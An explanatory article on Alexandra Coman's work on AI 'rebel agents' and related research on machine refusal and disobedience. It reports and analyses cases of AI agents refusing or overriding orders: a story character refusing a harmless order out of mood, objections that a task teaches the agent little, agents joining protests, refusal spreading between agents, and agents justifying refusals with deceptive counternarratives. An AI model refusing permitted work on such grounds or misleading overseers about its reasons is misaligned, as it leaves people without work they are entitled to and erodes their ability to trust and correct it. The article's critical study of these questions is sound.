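# Alexandra Coman on AI rebel agents and principled refusal by AI systems

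## Who is Alexandra Coman, and how did she come to study agents that refuse?

Alexandra Coman is a computer scientist best known for her work on AI rebel agents. An AI agent is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve goals. A rebel agent can object to or reject the goals and plans that others assign to it, or challenge how other agents behave, but it does not rebel by default. Coman developed the idea with several co-authors from 2014 on. She and David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory brought it to a wider readership in their 2018 *AI Magazine* article, *AI Rebel Agents*.

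### Career

The affiliations on her papers outline her career. In 2011 she was at Lehigh University in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where she wrote a series of papers with the computer scientist Héctor Muñoz-Avila. By September 2015 she had moved to the department of electrical and computer engineering and computer science at Ohio Northern University. In 2017 she was a National Research Council postdoctoral fellow at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where she worked with Aha.

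Her publications begin with a 2009 paper on computer networks and end in 2018, according to *Alexandra Coman*, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp. The page is incomplete, since it omits a 2017 paper by Coman and Aha that is listed in *Key Publications*, a workshop's reading list. Still, her work seems to have changed direction around 2018. *Thoughtful Surprise Generation as a Computational Creativity Challenge* (Mueller, Coman and Mayer, June 2018) is about a new subject for her, programs that come up with thoughtful surprises. Erik Mueller and Margaret Mayer are also named with her on patents for Capital One Services, part of the American bank Capital One. Patent Leaderboard's page *Alexandra Coman* lists eleven US patents for her there, issued between 2020 and 2025, several of them on chatbots. One of them, Coman and Mueller's *Sincerity-aware artificial intelligence-based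 conversational agents*, covers a chatbot that draws conclusions from what a user has written, decides whether to alter the truth of any of them, and stores its justification for including or omitting each one. Patents don't give inventors' job titles, and no public record establishes what post she has held since the fellowship.

### Many plans for one problem

Her first sustained subject was automated planning, a branch of AI. A planner starts from a description of the initial state, a goal, and a list of possible actions, each with the conditions it requires and the changes it brings about, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Usually one such sequence is enough, but diverse planning, as *Solution Diversity in Planning* (Coman, 2012) defined it, generates multiple different solutions for the same planning problem.

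The extra plans are most useful where a person and a program share the decisions, an arrangement that researchers call mixed-initiative planning. Someone who gets five near-copies of one route has not had much of a choice. To do better, the program needs a measure of how far two plans differ. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, begin with a distance D between two plans and define the diversity of a set as the average distance over all its pairs:

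Div(Π) = (sum of D(π, π′) over all pairs of plans in Π) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

Here Π is the set of plans, n is the number of plans, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. Suppose that, of four plans for a war game, two attack with archers, one with knights and one with catapults. The distance between two plans is 0 if they attack with the same type of unit and 1 if they don't. Only the two archer plans match, so five of the six pairs differ and the diversity is 5/6, or about 0.83. It would be 1 if every plan used a different unit and 0 if they all used the same one.

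The results then depend on the choice of D. A quantitative distance needs no knowledge of the domain. It can count the actions that occur in one plan but not in the other, but this treats all differences alike. Attacking with a catapult is as far from attacking with a battering ram as it is from building a wall, although a soldier would group the two siege engines together. A planner can also increase the count without limit by adding pointless actions, such as sending a delivery truck back and forth between two towns. A qualitative distance, like the one in the war-game example, uses some knowledge of what matters in the domain. Earlier researchers had supplied that knowledge through an extended description of the whole domain. Coman and Muñoz-Avila wanted to put the minimum of it into the distance measure and leave the rest of the planner unchanged.

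Their method produces the first plan as usual. For each later plan, the planner scores every possible next step on how little work seems to remain before the goal and how much the resulting plan would differ from those already in the set. A weight sets the balance between the two.

They tried this on three standard planning problems and then in Wargus, a real-time strategy game, where they could run the plans and observe the results. They used five scenarios on a small map of 32 by 32 tiles. For each scenario they generated sets of four plans with each of three planners. One planner used the qualitative distance (the type of attacking unit), one used the quantitative count of differing actions, and one occasionally made a random choice. They ran each plan four times against the game's built-in opponent and counted how many distinct average scores each set produced. Most sets produced three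 or four distinct scores with the qualitative distance and two with the quantitative distance, while the random planner's plans nearly always earned the same score. The averages were roughly 3.2, 2.3 and 1.1 distinct scores out of a possible four. The quantitative planner also tended to add useless actions to its plans.

The test was small and somewhat favored the qualitative distance, since Coman and Muñoz-Avila chose unit type partly because the score drops by different amounts when different units are lost. But it supports their main claim that a little well-placed knowledge of the domain yields plans that differ in their effects as well as on paper.

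One use they had in mind was computer opponents that vary in intelligence and ability, which makes a game more engaging. Game characters soon became a subject in their own right. dblp lists a 2012 paper by the same pair on "plan-based character diversity" and a 2013 paper on generating varied controllers for characters that no human plays. The 2015 paper on rebel agents cites none of the work on diversity, and the only visible links between the two lines of research are an interest in game characters and a co-author.

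### Characters with motives of their own

In the planning work, the planner can find many routes to a fixed goal but cannot drop that goal. A goal-reasoning agent can choose and change its own goals while it acts. In goal-driven autonomy, a common form of goal reasoning, the agent keeps comparing what it observes with what it expected. When the two differ, it looks for an explanation and may then adopt a new goal. A delivery robot that meets smoke in a corridor, for example, might put off the delivery and raise the alarm.

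In 2014 Coman and Muñoz-Avila applied this approach to fictional characters, in a paper for a workshop in Cork, Ireland. They wanted characters to be believable, so that an audience could imagine them having inner lives. Game characters easily lose this quality. For example, a character who fled a burning village as a child is hard to believe in if he walks back into the ruins without hesitating because the player clicked there. Coman and Muñoz-Avila proposed giving characters motives of their own, which could conflict with the goals or plans they were given. They called such a conflict a motivation discrepancy. A rebel agent looks for these conflicts, rather than the mismatches between expectation and observation used in goal-driven autonomy.

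In *Case-based Local and Global Percept Processing for Rebel Agents*, Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila (2015) restate the definition of rebel agents as motivated, goal-reasoning agents capable of "refusing" (their quotation marks) a goal, a plan or part of a plan that a human user or another agent has assigned. The agent's response depends on how intense the conflict appears to it. If the conflict is intense enough, the agent may generate a new goal that safeguards its motivation, so refusal can involve doing something else as well as not doing what was asked.

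### The box and the traffic cones

The second author, Kellen Gillespie, worked at Knexus Research Corporation and had co-written a paper on eBotworks, a platform for simulating robots that take commands in ordinary language. A user can type "Go here" and click on a spot on the map, and the robot drives there. By default, these robots perceive everything objectively, which helps them steer around obstacles but doesn't help in building a character. Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila therefore proposed making the robots' perception partial and influenced by mood, and illustrated the idea with three versions of a short scenario.

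In every version, the agent starts in a neutral mood with orders to go to a target location. On the way it passes a box and then a driving course lined with traffic cones. The versions differ only in what the agent remembers about the box.

If the memory holds nothing, the box leaves the agent unmoved. It takes in the cones as a whole scene, recognises a driving course, which is a thing it "enjoys", and continues in a slightly better mood. If the box has happy associations, the agent's mood improves there and then, stays good at the cones, and the agent again continues. The version with unhappy associations goes differently:

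1. The agent perceives the box, and the box brings back a memory with negative emotions attached.
2. The agent's mood changes from neutral to negative.
3. The negative mood narrows its perception. When it reaches the cones it largely ignores the driving course and fixes on a detail, the colour of the cones, which is close to that of the box.
4. The colour recalls a sad event from the past, such as a collision, and the mood becomes more intensely negative.
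5. The mood reaches the rebellion threshold, the level of intensity at which the agent stops complying.
6. The agent rebels against the goal of reaching the target location.

The third step comes from psychology. In 1977 David Navon argued that people take in the overall form of a scene before its details. Later researchers connected this habit with good moods, and a preference for details with stress and sadness. Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila caution that the tendency does not hold for all people at all times, and that strong motivation can narrow attention too. They wanted behaviour that looks believable from outside, and did not claim to model the mind.

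They used case-based reasoning for the agent's memories, in which a program handles a new situation by retrieving the most similar past case. Each case would pair something the agent had perceived with the emotion that accompanied it. An earlier system by other researchers had triggered characters' memories by map coordinates. Coordinates are easy to compare, but people are reminded of the past by a place's sights, sounds and smells, and coordinates are of little use if these change beyond recognition. So the agent would compare scenes by their contents. Each scene would be structured as a hierarchy, with the whole at the top and its parts below, and the agent's mood would determine the level at which it looked for similarities. This is hard to do well because two scenes may break down into quite different parts, so they suggested a first simplification of treating a scene as a collection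 of objects and ignoring their positions.

A full model of personality would have been a large undertaking, so the proposal was to let users supply the agent's emotions through the chat window. A user would click on the box and type "sad", and from then on the box would make the agent sad. Different users would give their agents different "emotional baggage". The agent would also report its mood and what it was attending to in text messages, so that an onlooker could understand why it had balked. Without those messages, the agent in the third version would look faulty to most people.

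The refusal in that version protects nobody. The cones are harmless, nothing is wrong with the order, and the agent would have enjoyed the same course on a better day. This is an advantage in a fictional character, since people in stories do turn back for reasons that have more to do with their past than with what lies ahead, but a machine with a job to do would have a defect that users had added by hand.

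Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila propose a design for a prototype and report no experiment. Until then, eBotworks had mostly handled finding paths and avoiding obstacles. The paper gives no value for the rebellion threshold and does not say what new goal the agent would adopt after rebelling. It also does not test the claim the design most needs, that an audience would find such an agent more believable than an obedient one.

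They did see a use for rebel agents outside fiction, in mixed-initiative work, where an agent may use information its human collaborator lacks to decide when to reject a command. For example, a robot may see that a floor has given way when the person who sent it there cannot. This is a much better reason to refuse than a mood, and it requires neither autobiographical memories nor emotions. The 2015 paper mentions this possibility in a single sentence. In *The AI Rebellion*, Aha and Coman (2017) judged that the earlier definition had kept rebel agents within "a limiting context of goal reasoning", and they widened it well beyond story characters.

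## What is a rebel agent, and why should an AI ever refuse?

In 2017, Aha and Coman widened the definition to cover any AI agent that can object to its orders or to how other agents behave. The agent no longer has to reason about its own goals, as the story characters of 2014 and 2015 did. Aha and Coman call whoever the agent rebels against the Interactor. This may be a person or another program, and may be the agent's commander, its operator or just a teammate.

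A rebel agent and the Interactor have to work together, often toward the same goal, and are not normally opponents. Aha and Coman use "rebellion" for reluctance, protest, refusal and similar attitudes, though they admit the word may be too strong for some of these. The definition does not imply violence or superhuman intelligence.

Such a broad term has a drawback. In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warned against confusing behaviour that merely fails to conform with true disobedience. A robot vacuum cleaner with a flat battery leaves the floor dirty, but it isn't disobeying anybody. The 2018 article includes such cases. According to Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, it also covers unintentional disobedience, such as a robot's misunderstanding of a command. The argument for rebel agents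 is about deliberate refusals, since misunderstandings are undesirable.

### Cara's seven refusals

Aha and Coman open their case with a person named Cara, at seven moments in her life.

| Scenario | What Cara does | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | As a small child, angrily says "no" to her parents | Development of a personal identity |
| 2 | As an actor in a high-school film, argues with the director about how to deliver her lines | A believable character |
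| 3 | In a psychology experiment at college, does not go along with the majority's wrong answer | Saying what she believes to be true |
| 4 | Early in her career, would rather not take a new post in which she expects to learn little | Self-actualization, or making the most of her abilities |
| 5 | As an engineer, refuses to go on with a project unless her supervisor delays the release to fix a potentially lethal flaw | Ethics and safety |
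| 6 | As a teammate, refuses a task that she believes would overstrain colleagues she knows well | Team solidarity |
| 7 | Leads a protest campaign for a social group whose rights, she believes, a dominant group fails to uphold | Social justice |

Most readers will side with Cara in most of these scenes. Aha and Coman then suppose that her name stands for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent". Such a machine usually brings to mind a robot uprising, a frightening version of the seventh scene. They argue that this familiar story distracts from more ordinary refusals, which could be as useful from a machine as from a person.

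They also argue that when people and AI agents work in a team, every member should be committed to safety, ethical behaviour and solidarity, and so should resist any action that undermines them. If an engineer ought to object to a flaw that could kill users, a program that does part of the engineering and detects the same flaw ought to object too.

Aha and Coman trace most rebellion to a difference between what the agent knows and what the Interactor knows. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot and a person carrying a box through a warehouse. The robot sees a dangerous obstacle behind the person, so it stops and warns them, although its orders were to take the box to its destination. The difference can also be in subjective information, such as the agent's own motivation or what it remembers of its teammates'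 strengths and weaknesses.

This is the best argument because it doesn't depend on machines resembling people. The person with the box would want the robot to stop, whatever they thought about robots having attitudes.

### The grounds for refusal

Aha and Coman put ethics and safety first among the motives for rebellion. An agent can refuse a task it judges unethical or unsafe, and try to dissuade a person from acting unethically. Team solidarity and trust come next. An agent may have to say no to an outsider on the team's behalf, or to its own teammates. Each refusal strains trust, but trust can also grow afterwards. Cara's reputation as an engineer may well improve once people learn why she held up the release.

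The earlier work on story characters explored the motive of believability. An AI actor could argue with its drama manager, the program that directs an interactive story, much as Cara argues with her director. Aha and Coman now see a use for believability outside fiction too. An agent that asserts itself convincingly encourages people to treat it as a rational being with beliefs and goals, an attitude the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. They cite research in which people who took this stance toward AI collaborators performed better on the shared task. In their 2018 article, Coman and Aha add two purposes to the list, executing tasks correctly and providing or supporting diverse points of view.

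Self-actualization is harder to defend as a reason to object. An agent could use it to object to a task that does not suit its strengths or would teach it little. The objection about strengths is sensible, since a robot with a weak gripper should point out that another robot would lift better. But someone who needs a dull job done has little reason to accept the objection that the machine would learn nothing from it, unless the learning would benefit them later.

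Aha and Coman also consider AI agents that protest for social justice. They say that an agent protesting on behalf of its own oppressed group "can be problematic", and suggest that it might instead "identify" or "sympathize" with a human group, possibly a minority, and support that group's protest. They do not say who would choose the group. People on opposite sides of a political dispute could each build such an agent, and both agents would meet the definition of a rebel agent.

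Aha and Coman leave open what personal identity, the motive behind the small child's "no", would mean for an AI agent, and whether some form of machine learning could benefit from it.

### Types of rebellion, and robots that had already refused

The framework sorts rebellion along three dimensions, one of which is expression. The child's visible anger is explicit rebellion. Cara's behaviour in the psychology experiment is implicit, because she never criticises the majority and only gives a different answer. In *The Ideal Rebellion*, Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018) later applied the framework to their own agent and took "implicit" to mean a disagreement that the agent keeps to itself. The difference matters in practice because an Interactor can respond to a disagreement only if the agent reveals it.

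Another dimension is focus. Rebellion is inward-oriented if it concerns the agent's own behaviour and outward-oriented if it concerns the Interactor's. The last dimension is who starts the exchange. Rebellion is reactive if the Interactor does, usually with a request, and proactive if the agent does, by objecting to something it has noticed. Aha and Coman borrow names from social psychology for two of the combinations. Non-compliance is inward-oriented and reactive, as when the child rejects her parents' request. Non-conformity is inward-oriented and proactive, a refusal to change one's behaviour in order to fit in.

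These categories also let them classify robots that other researchers had already built or proposed. Their example of non-compliance is the work of Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*. Before it accepts an instruction, the robot in that work has to establish that it knows how to carry it out, that it is physically able to, that it can do so now given its other goals, that its social role obliges it to, and that no norm forbids it. Briggs and Scheutz combined obligation and norms in one rule:

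obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

An agent adopts an action as a goal if it is obligated to do it and not permitted to leave it undone. A supervisor's wishes create an obligation, except for certain goals reserved for an administrator. The agent is permitted to leave an action undone when the action is unsafe, meaning that it could harm any agent, including the robot.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot sat down and stood up on command, but it refused an order to walk forward off the edge of a raised surface because its sonar had found no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that it was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward. The promise worked because the rule linking missing support to harm allowed exceptions. None of the rules they set out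 makes the robot check that anyone is in a position to catch it.

Refusal can also be physical. Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas (2015), in *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot*, built a powered tool that stores information about its user's task. It guides the user by pointing its tip toward the goal or away from a mistake, and it can refuse actions that conflict with the task. In one test, volunteers used it to pick coloured tiles from bins and lay them in a set pattern. According to Boggs and colleagues, the tool would not release a tile held over the wrong spot. This refusal is easy to justify because it only prevents a slip in a pattern the user is trying to complete.

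Aha and Coman found outward-oriented rebellion in two other projects. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton (2011) proposed agents that model a person's thinking to decide whether to tell them that they are departing from expected behaviour. Borenstein and Arkin (2016) explored "ethical nudges", in which a robot tries to steer a person toward acceptable conduct. Both agents come close to supervising the person instead of refusing a task, and many people might find supervision harder to accept than refusal.

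### The four stages of a refusal

Aha and Coman divide an episode of rebellion into pre-rebellion, rebellion deliberation, rebellion execution and post-rebellion. They distinguish motivating factors, which provide the drive to rebel, from supporting factors, which help determine whether and how the agent goes ahead. They give one line of code as an example of a possible trigger, `if (discontent > 5) rebel();`, but don't specify what "discontent" measures.

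The scenario in which Cara protects her colleagues can show how the parts fit together. Suppose she is a scheduling agent on a repair crew, and "discontent" is the total hours of overtime the crew can expect this week. This meaning and all the numbers except the threshold of 5 are invented for the example.

During pre-rebellion, the agent observes its teammates. Over many months, it has learned who tires quickly and who never complains. This week it counts 4 hours of overtime, which is below the threshold, so it keeps working. It may already be considering how to phrase a refusal without damaging its relationship with the supervisor.

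Deliberation starts when the supervisor asks the crew to fit in another repair by Friday. The agent estimates that the job would add 3 hours, which brings discontent, the motivating factor, to 7. The main supporting factor, which Aha and Coman take from research on human protest, is efficacy, the expectation that an objection will achieve something. Perhaps the supervisor has moved the deadline after three of the agent's last four objections, a success rate of 75%. The sample rule doesn't use this figure, so a designer would need to add a condition, such as requiring efficacy above 50%. According to Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Coman and Aha had also included inhibiting factors in this stage by 2018. One such factor might be that a customer would have no heating until the repair is done.

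The agent rebels unless the inhibiting factors outweigh the others. Here the inhibiting factors total 5 and the others total 7, so the agent tells the supervisor that the crew should not take the job this week, gives the overtime figures and proposes Monday instead.

In post-rebellion, the agent's next step depends on the supervisor's answer. If another customer has cancelled and freed 4 hours, discontent falls to 3 and the agent can withdraw its objection. If the supervisor only repeats the order, discontent stays at 7 and the rule makes the agent refuse every time. Aha and Coman allow the agent either to reaffirm its objection or to drop it, but they give no rule for choosing. They expect the agent to attend to trust afterwards.

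In a real episode, the stages can overlap or drop out, and the agent can deliberate again in the middle of a refusal and end it as a result. The trigger can be a threshold, but Aha and Coman also consider a single event that is enough by itself, a list of conditions like Briggs and Scheutz's, and a forecast of what would happen if the agent complied. The worked example uses a forecast, since the crew has not yet worked the extra hours.

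The threshold of 5 has no justification, yet it greatly affects when the agent objects. If it were 8, the agent would say nothing while the same crew worked seven hours of overtime.

### Social awareness and counternarrative intelligence

Two more publications extended the framework in 2017. Coman and Aha wrote *Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion* with Benjamin Johnson and Gordon Briggs for a workshop whose papers appear in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The paper adds scenarios from military unmanned vehicles and from computational social creativity, the study of creative work by groups of interacting programs. An unmanned vehicle is under a chain of command, while a group of creative programs may have nobody in charge, so "refusal" has to cover both disobeying an order and dissenting among equals. The other publication, *Cognitive Support for Rebel Agents*, is about social awareness and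 counternarrative intelligence, two abilities that Coman and Aha took up again in the 2018 article.

The 2018 article uses three main examples, which Mirsky and Stone list as a furniture-moving robot, a personal assistant and an observer on a hiring committee. It also distinguishes agents by whether their designers meant them to be able to rebel, and by whether they act for their own benefit or for someone else's. These distinctions separate a care robot that refuses a dangerous command from one that takes a detour to gather data for its own purposes, although both are rebel agents.

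Coman and Aha include social awareness because refusal among people has deep social and cognitive implications. Based on the earlier framework, this awareness could include modeling the Interactor's emotions to judge whether it is a good moment to object, and modeling teammates' emotions to decide whether to object on their behalf. The same skills bring risks. Aha and Coman mention that rebellion could spread from agent to agent through emotional contagion, with "possibly problematic implications". They also ask about the ethics of an agent detecting rebellion in others and using that information in its own decisions.

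Counternarrative intelligence is skill at telling a different story about a situation to express or justify a refusal. Coman and Aha note that an agent may use such stories "either sincerely or deceptively". In the repair-crew example, the supervisor might say that the crew has time to spare because it has met every deadline. The agent could answer that the crew met them only by working unpaid overtime. This counternarrative is sincere if the records confirm it and the overtime is why the agent objects. The same story is deceptive if the agent objects for another reason and chooses this one because the supervisor is likely to believe it.

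This complicates a common answer to worries about rebel agents, which is that they should be able to explain their behaviour. Dannenhauer and colleagues reach that conclusion because an agent able to rebel is less predictable to those around it. But a persuasive explanation is reassuring only if it gives the agent's actual reason, and an agent skilled in counternarratives could persuade people without giving it.

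### Knowing when the agent is right

Cara's scenarios are most convincing when the reader is told that she is right. Aha and Coman state that the majority's answer in the experiment is wrong and that the engineering project has a flaw. In the scenarios about her teammates and the protest campaign, they write only that she *believes* something, and the reader has to trust her judgment. An agent at work can likewise only ever believe that it is right, because its sensors, memory or estimates may be wrong.

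The argument from information is not conclusive, because the Interactor may also know things that the agent doesn't. The repair crew's supervisor knew about the cancellation. Before that came out, the agent's refusal was reasonable but mistaken.

The assumption is explicit in a recent formal model, Hornig and Mirsky's *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), in which a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys, like a blind person and a guide dog. The leader can tell only whether an action reaches the goal. The follower can also tell, without error, whether it is harmful. The follower scores +1 for refusing a harmful action, −1 for refusing a harmless one, −1 for obeying a harmful one and 0 for obeying a harmless one. Its best policy is therefore simply to refuse the harmful actions and obey the rest.

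The policy changes if the follower has only an estimate p of the probability of harm. Looking one step ahead, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 for refusing and −p for obeying, so refusing is better whenever p is greater than 1/3. An agent that put the chance of harm at 40% would refuse a command it considered probably harmless. This may be right for a guide dog at a busy crossing, where one bad step can kill, but it would be maddening in an office assistant. Different rewards would change the threshold, but p would still be the agent's own estimate, which a faulty sensor would distort. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real AI systems make mistakes and that such a follower could obey a harmful command.

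Briggs and Scheutz avoided part of this difficulty by deciding in advance what counts as unsafe and letting a person supply exceptions. Their robot could learn from a person that an action it had judged unsafe was safe, but anyone it listened to could also get it to walk off an edge by making a false promise. A robot that accepted no exceptions could not be misled this way, but it would keep refusing safe commands if a broken sonar falsely indicated danger.

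Slavkovik and colleagues start from the premise that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong. They require a machine to give reasons for every refusal, and they would let people override many refusals, but not one that protects bystanders. Reasons help most when a person can check them. The person carrying the box can turn round and look for the obstacle, and the supervisor can look up the overtime records. There is no comparable check on a claim that a task is unjust or would teach the agent too little, so the Interactor would have very little basis for deciding how far to trust the agent's judgment.

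## What have other researchers built and argued on this basis?

In 2018 Boggs, Aha and two colleagues built a working agent that covers three of the framework's four stages. They left out pre-rebellion because their agent only reacts to orders and doesn't prepare for them.

### A drone that objects

The agent controls a simulated drone that sprays herbicide on invasive plants. An operator on the ground, also a program, knows where these plants grow and sends each drone to a target. The spray kills every plant within one square of the drone. The programmers gave the drones a second goal, to harm endangered plants as little as possible.

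A drone objects whenever it detects an endangered plant close to its target. It tells the operator which plants are at risk and suggests other goals if it can find any. The operator can accept the objection or insist on the order. If the operator insists, the drone makes the final decision on whether to comply.

Both decisions are random. Boggs and colleagues call the operator's chance of insisting its "resolve" and the drone's chance of giving in its "rebelliousness". The second name is confusing because a drone with a higher value rebels less, so "compliance" is a clearer term. The drone sprays on a disputed order only if the operator insists and the drone gives in. With a resolve of 0.75 and a compliance of 0.5, the chance of that is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%.

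Boggs and colleagues ran their experiments with five drones and one operator on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. They varied the density of plants, the ratio of endangered to invasive plants, the operator's resolve and the drones' compliance, and ran each combination three times. They compared the same drones at different settings and did not test a rival system. The closest they came to testing an obedient drone was a setting in which the operator always insisted and the drones always gave in.

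As resolve rose from 0 to 1, the share of invasive plants destroyed rose by about 60 percentage points, and the share of endangered plants that survived fell by about as much. Raising compliance from 0 to 1 moved both shares in the same directions, but by only about 20 points. Boggs and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a drone's stubbornness matters only if the operator insists. But an operator's resolve also matters only if the drone might give in, and the two numbers count equally in the multiplication above. The gap probably has another cause, perhaps how the simulation handles repeated orders.

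Stubborn drones scored better when a surviving endangered plant counted for twice as much as a destroyed invasive one, and worse when the weights were reversed. With equal weights, stubbornness made no difference. The "ideal rebellion" of the paper's title therefore depends on what the people behind the mission value. Boggs and colleagues conclude that a drone would have to estimate both this and the operator's resolve, though their drones estimate neither. The drones also choose at random whether to hold out, regardless of how much is at stake, so a drone may hold out over one endangered plant and give in over five.

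In 2019, Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Aha continued the work on story characters in *Computational Models of Rebel Agent Behavior for Interactive Narrative*. They defined betrayal, revenge and justice as changes in what a character intends, and suggested that revenge may fall outside Aha and Coman's framework because it is not constructive. They proposed a test with human readers but did not run it.

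### Rebels against obedient agents

Muñoz-Avila, Coman's co-author on the story characters, made a direct comparison with obedient agents in *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026). *R-HTN* uses hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which breaks a large task into smaller ones until only single actions remain. It adds directives, tests that detect a forbidden state, such as a drone inside a hazard zone. Before each move, the agent applies these tests to its current state and to the state the move would produce.

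In one simulation, five drones fly to assigned destinations on a grid with ten hazard zones. In most runs, the zones disappear and reappear elsewhere. A compliant drone ignores them. If its next move would take it into a zone, a nonadaptive rebel stops and waits for a new command, while an adaptive rebel looks for a way around. Each figure is an average over 100 episodes, and the ranges cover different rates at which the zones move.

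| Type of drone | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive rebel | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive rebel | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The scoring explains much of the adaptive drones' lead over the compliant ones. Each drone starts with 38 points and loses 1 for an ordinary step but 20 for a step into, out of or within a hazard zone, so two such steps use up its points and it stops. A detour is also a very mild form of rebellion, since the user wanted the drones to avoid the zones anyway. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could treat the zones as an ordinary safety constraint. The result for the nonadaptive drones is more informative because it shows the drawback of refusing without looking for an alternative. These drones broke no rules, but they reached about half as many destinations as the adaptive ones.

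The other simulation in *R-HTN* replaces the hazard zones with monsters and the drones with a cowardly game character that a player sends to collect gold. The character walks around monsters and abandons the task if one is standing on the gold. It never died, whereas the compliant character died in more than half of the episodes.

Refusal is harder to judge when breaking off a task would help somebody else. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, simulated a rescue vehicle with orders to save one victim, who will die if it arrives too late. In their example the assigned victim is John, and the vehicle passes near another victim, Sheila, on its way to him. They compared five designs:

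- The amoral agent goes straight to John, through hazard zones if necessary.
- The deontic agent also goes to John, but avoids hazard zones where it can.
- The utilitarian agent turns aside for another victim whenever that raises its utility score.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent turns aside in the same way, but avoids hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent avoids hazard zones too, and turns aside only if it can still save John.

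In the example, the utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic agents both pick up Sheila and reach John too late. The dutiful agent saves John and then has time for a third victim, Max. The utility score is

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The utilitarian agent compares its present score with the score it would have just after picking up Sheila. Having her on board adds 50 points, minus the points lost on the trip. John must still be alive at that moment, because his death would subtract 100 points and the agent would not have turned aside. He dies later, so the comparison leaves out his death. John therefore dies more because the agent looks only a short way ahead than because it is utilitarian. An agent that looked further ahead would see that saving Sheila and losing John leaves it no better off than saving John and losing Sheila.

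In the experiments, the dutiful agent completed a high share of its assigned rescues and still saved other victims. Of the three agents that depart from their orders, it does so least readily, because it departs only when it can still carry them out.

### The RaD-AI workshops

Researchers on these agents have met regularly since 2022 at the workshop Rebellion and Disobedience in AI (RaD-AI), part of the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The workshop's first call for papers came from Aha, Reuth Mirsky, a computer scientist then at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. They wanted to challenge the assumption that a good agent obeys commands and behaves predictably.

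In their call for the second RaD-AI meeting, held on 30 May 2023, the organisers asked, "When and how should an artificial agent rebel, reject a command, or otherwise disobey?" In a longer call for the same meeting, they acknowledged that there had not been much research on the subject. The programme supports this, since eight of its twelve papers had already been accepted at AAMAS or another conference.

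The sessions followed a five-step model that Mirsky and Stone had published in 2021. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out the steps, which are easiest to follow with a robot guide dog at a road:

1. Global objectives: the robot has a standing aim, to keep its owner safe.
2. Local objectives: it takes in the owner's command to go forward.
3. Plan recognition: it infers that the owner means to cross here.
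4. Consistency check: it sees a car coming and finds that the plan conflicts with the standing aim.
5. Mediation: it decides whether to refuse, ask a question or suggest another place to cross.

The AAMAS (2023) programme lists three invited speakers. Liz Sonenberg of the University of Melbourne spoke about agents that model what people think. Joel Leibo of DeepMind discussed why social norms form and when it makes sense to conform to them, and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University argued against rebel robots. In the session on consistency checks, Ursula Addison, Matthew Molineaux and Othalia Larue presented "Towards An Ethical Rebellion System". Ram Rachum, Yonatan Nakar and Mirsky presented a test environment for stubbornness between agents whose incentives align. Gordon Briggs argued that an agent rejecting a command should add something constructive to its justification, much as the herbicide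 drones do when they propose other goals.

The workshop has met every year since. In 2024 it held a panel on whether disobedience is acceptable when it is for a person's own good. The Detroit meeting in May 2025 had a session on language models. The RaD-AI (2025) programme includes an early version of *R-HTN* and a paper on GPT-4 as a moral reasoner that helps robots decide which commands to reject. In the call for the next meeting, *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI*, Mirsky (2025) counts training language models to avoid harmful output as a form of non-compliance, which brings ordinary chatbots into a subject that began with game characters.

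The workshop's website lists *AI Rebel Agents* first among its key publications, though Coman has not been one of the organisers. The 2023 calls list Aha, Briggs, Mirsky, Rachum, Kantwon Rogers and Stone, and the 2022 and 2026 calls do not name her either. She does not appear as a speaker or author in the programmes from 2023 to 2026.

### Objections from within

Scheutz criticizes the idea of rebel robots, even though Aha and Coman used his own robot, which refused to walk off an edge, as their example of non-compliance. In the abstract of his 2023 talk, he argues that people neither have nor want rebel robots, but need robots that have at least a basic understanding of human normative expectations and can reject instructions on those grounds. He had already argued for such robots in 2016, in *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, which concluded that "robots must be able to disobey in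 order to obey". A robot that knows the laws, moral norms and etiquette people expect it to respect can refuse a single order and still do what people in general want.

This dispute is partly about terminology. Scheutz's robot fits Aha and Coman's definition of a rebel agent, but their definition also includes refusals that Scheutz's standard would rule out. The story character that turns back because a traffic cone reminds it of a sad event is not upholding any norm, and neither is a machine that objects to a task because it would learn nothing. The herbicide drone would meet Scheutz's standard if its concern for endangered plants reflects a rule that people hold, though it would be hard to defend choosing at random when the rule applies.

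Scheutz's standard is better for a machine with a job to do, because people can check a refusal against it. But it does not settle what the machine should do when norms conflict. Scheutz wrote in 2016 that robots should never perform illegal actions. Slavkovik and colleagues consider a robot taxi whose passenger demands an illegal U-turn to get to hospital sooner. They would let the passenger force the turn if the passenger understands that it breaks the law and accepts liability.

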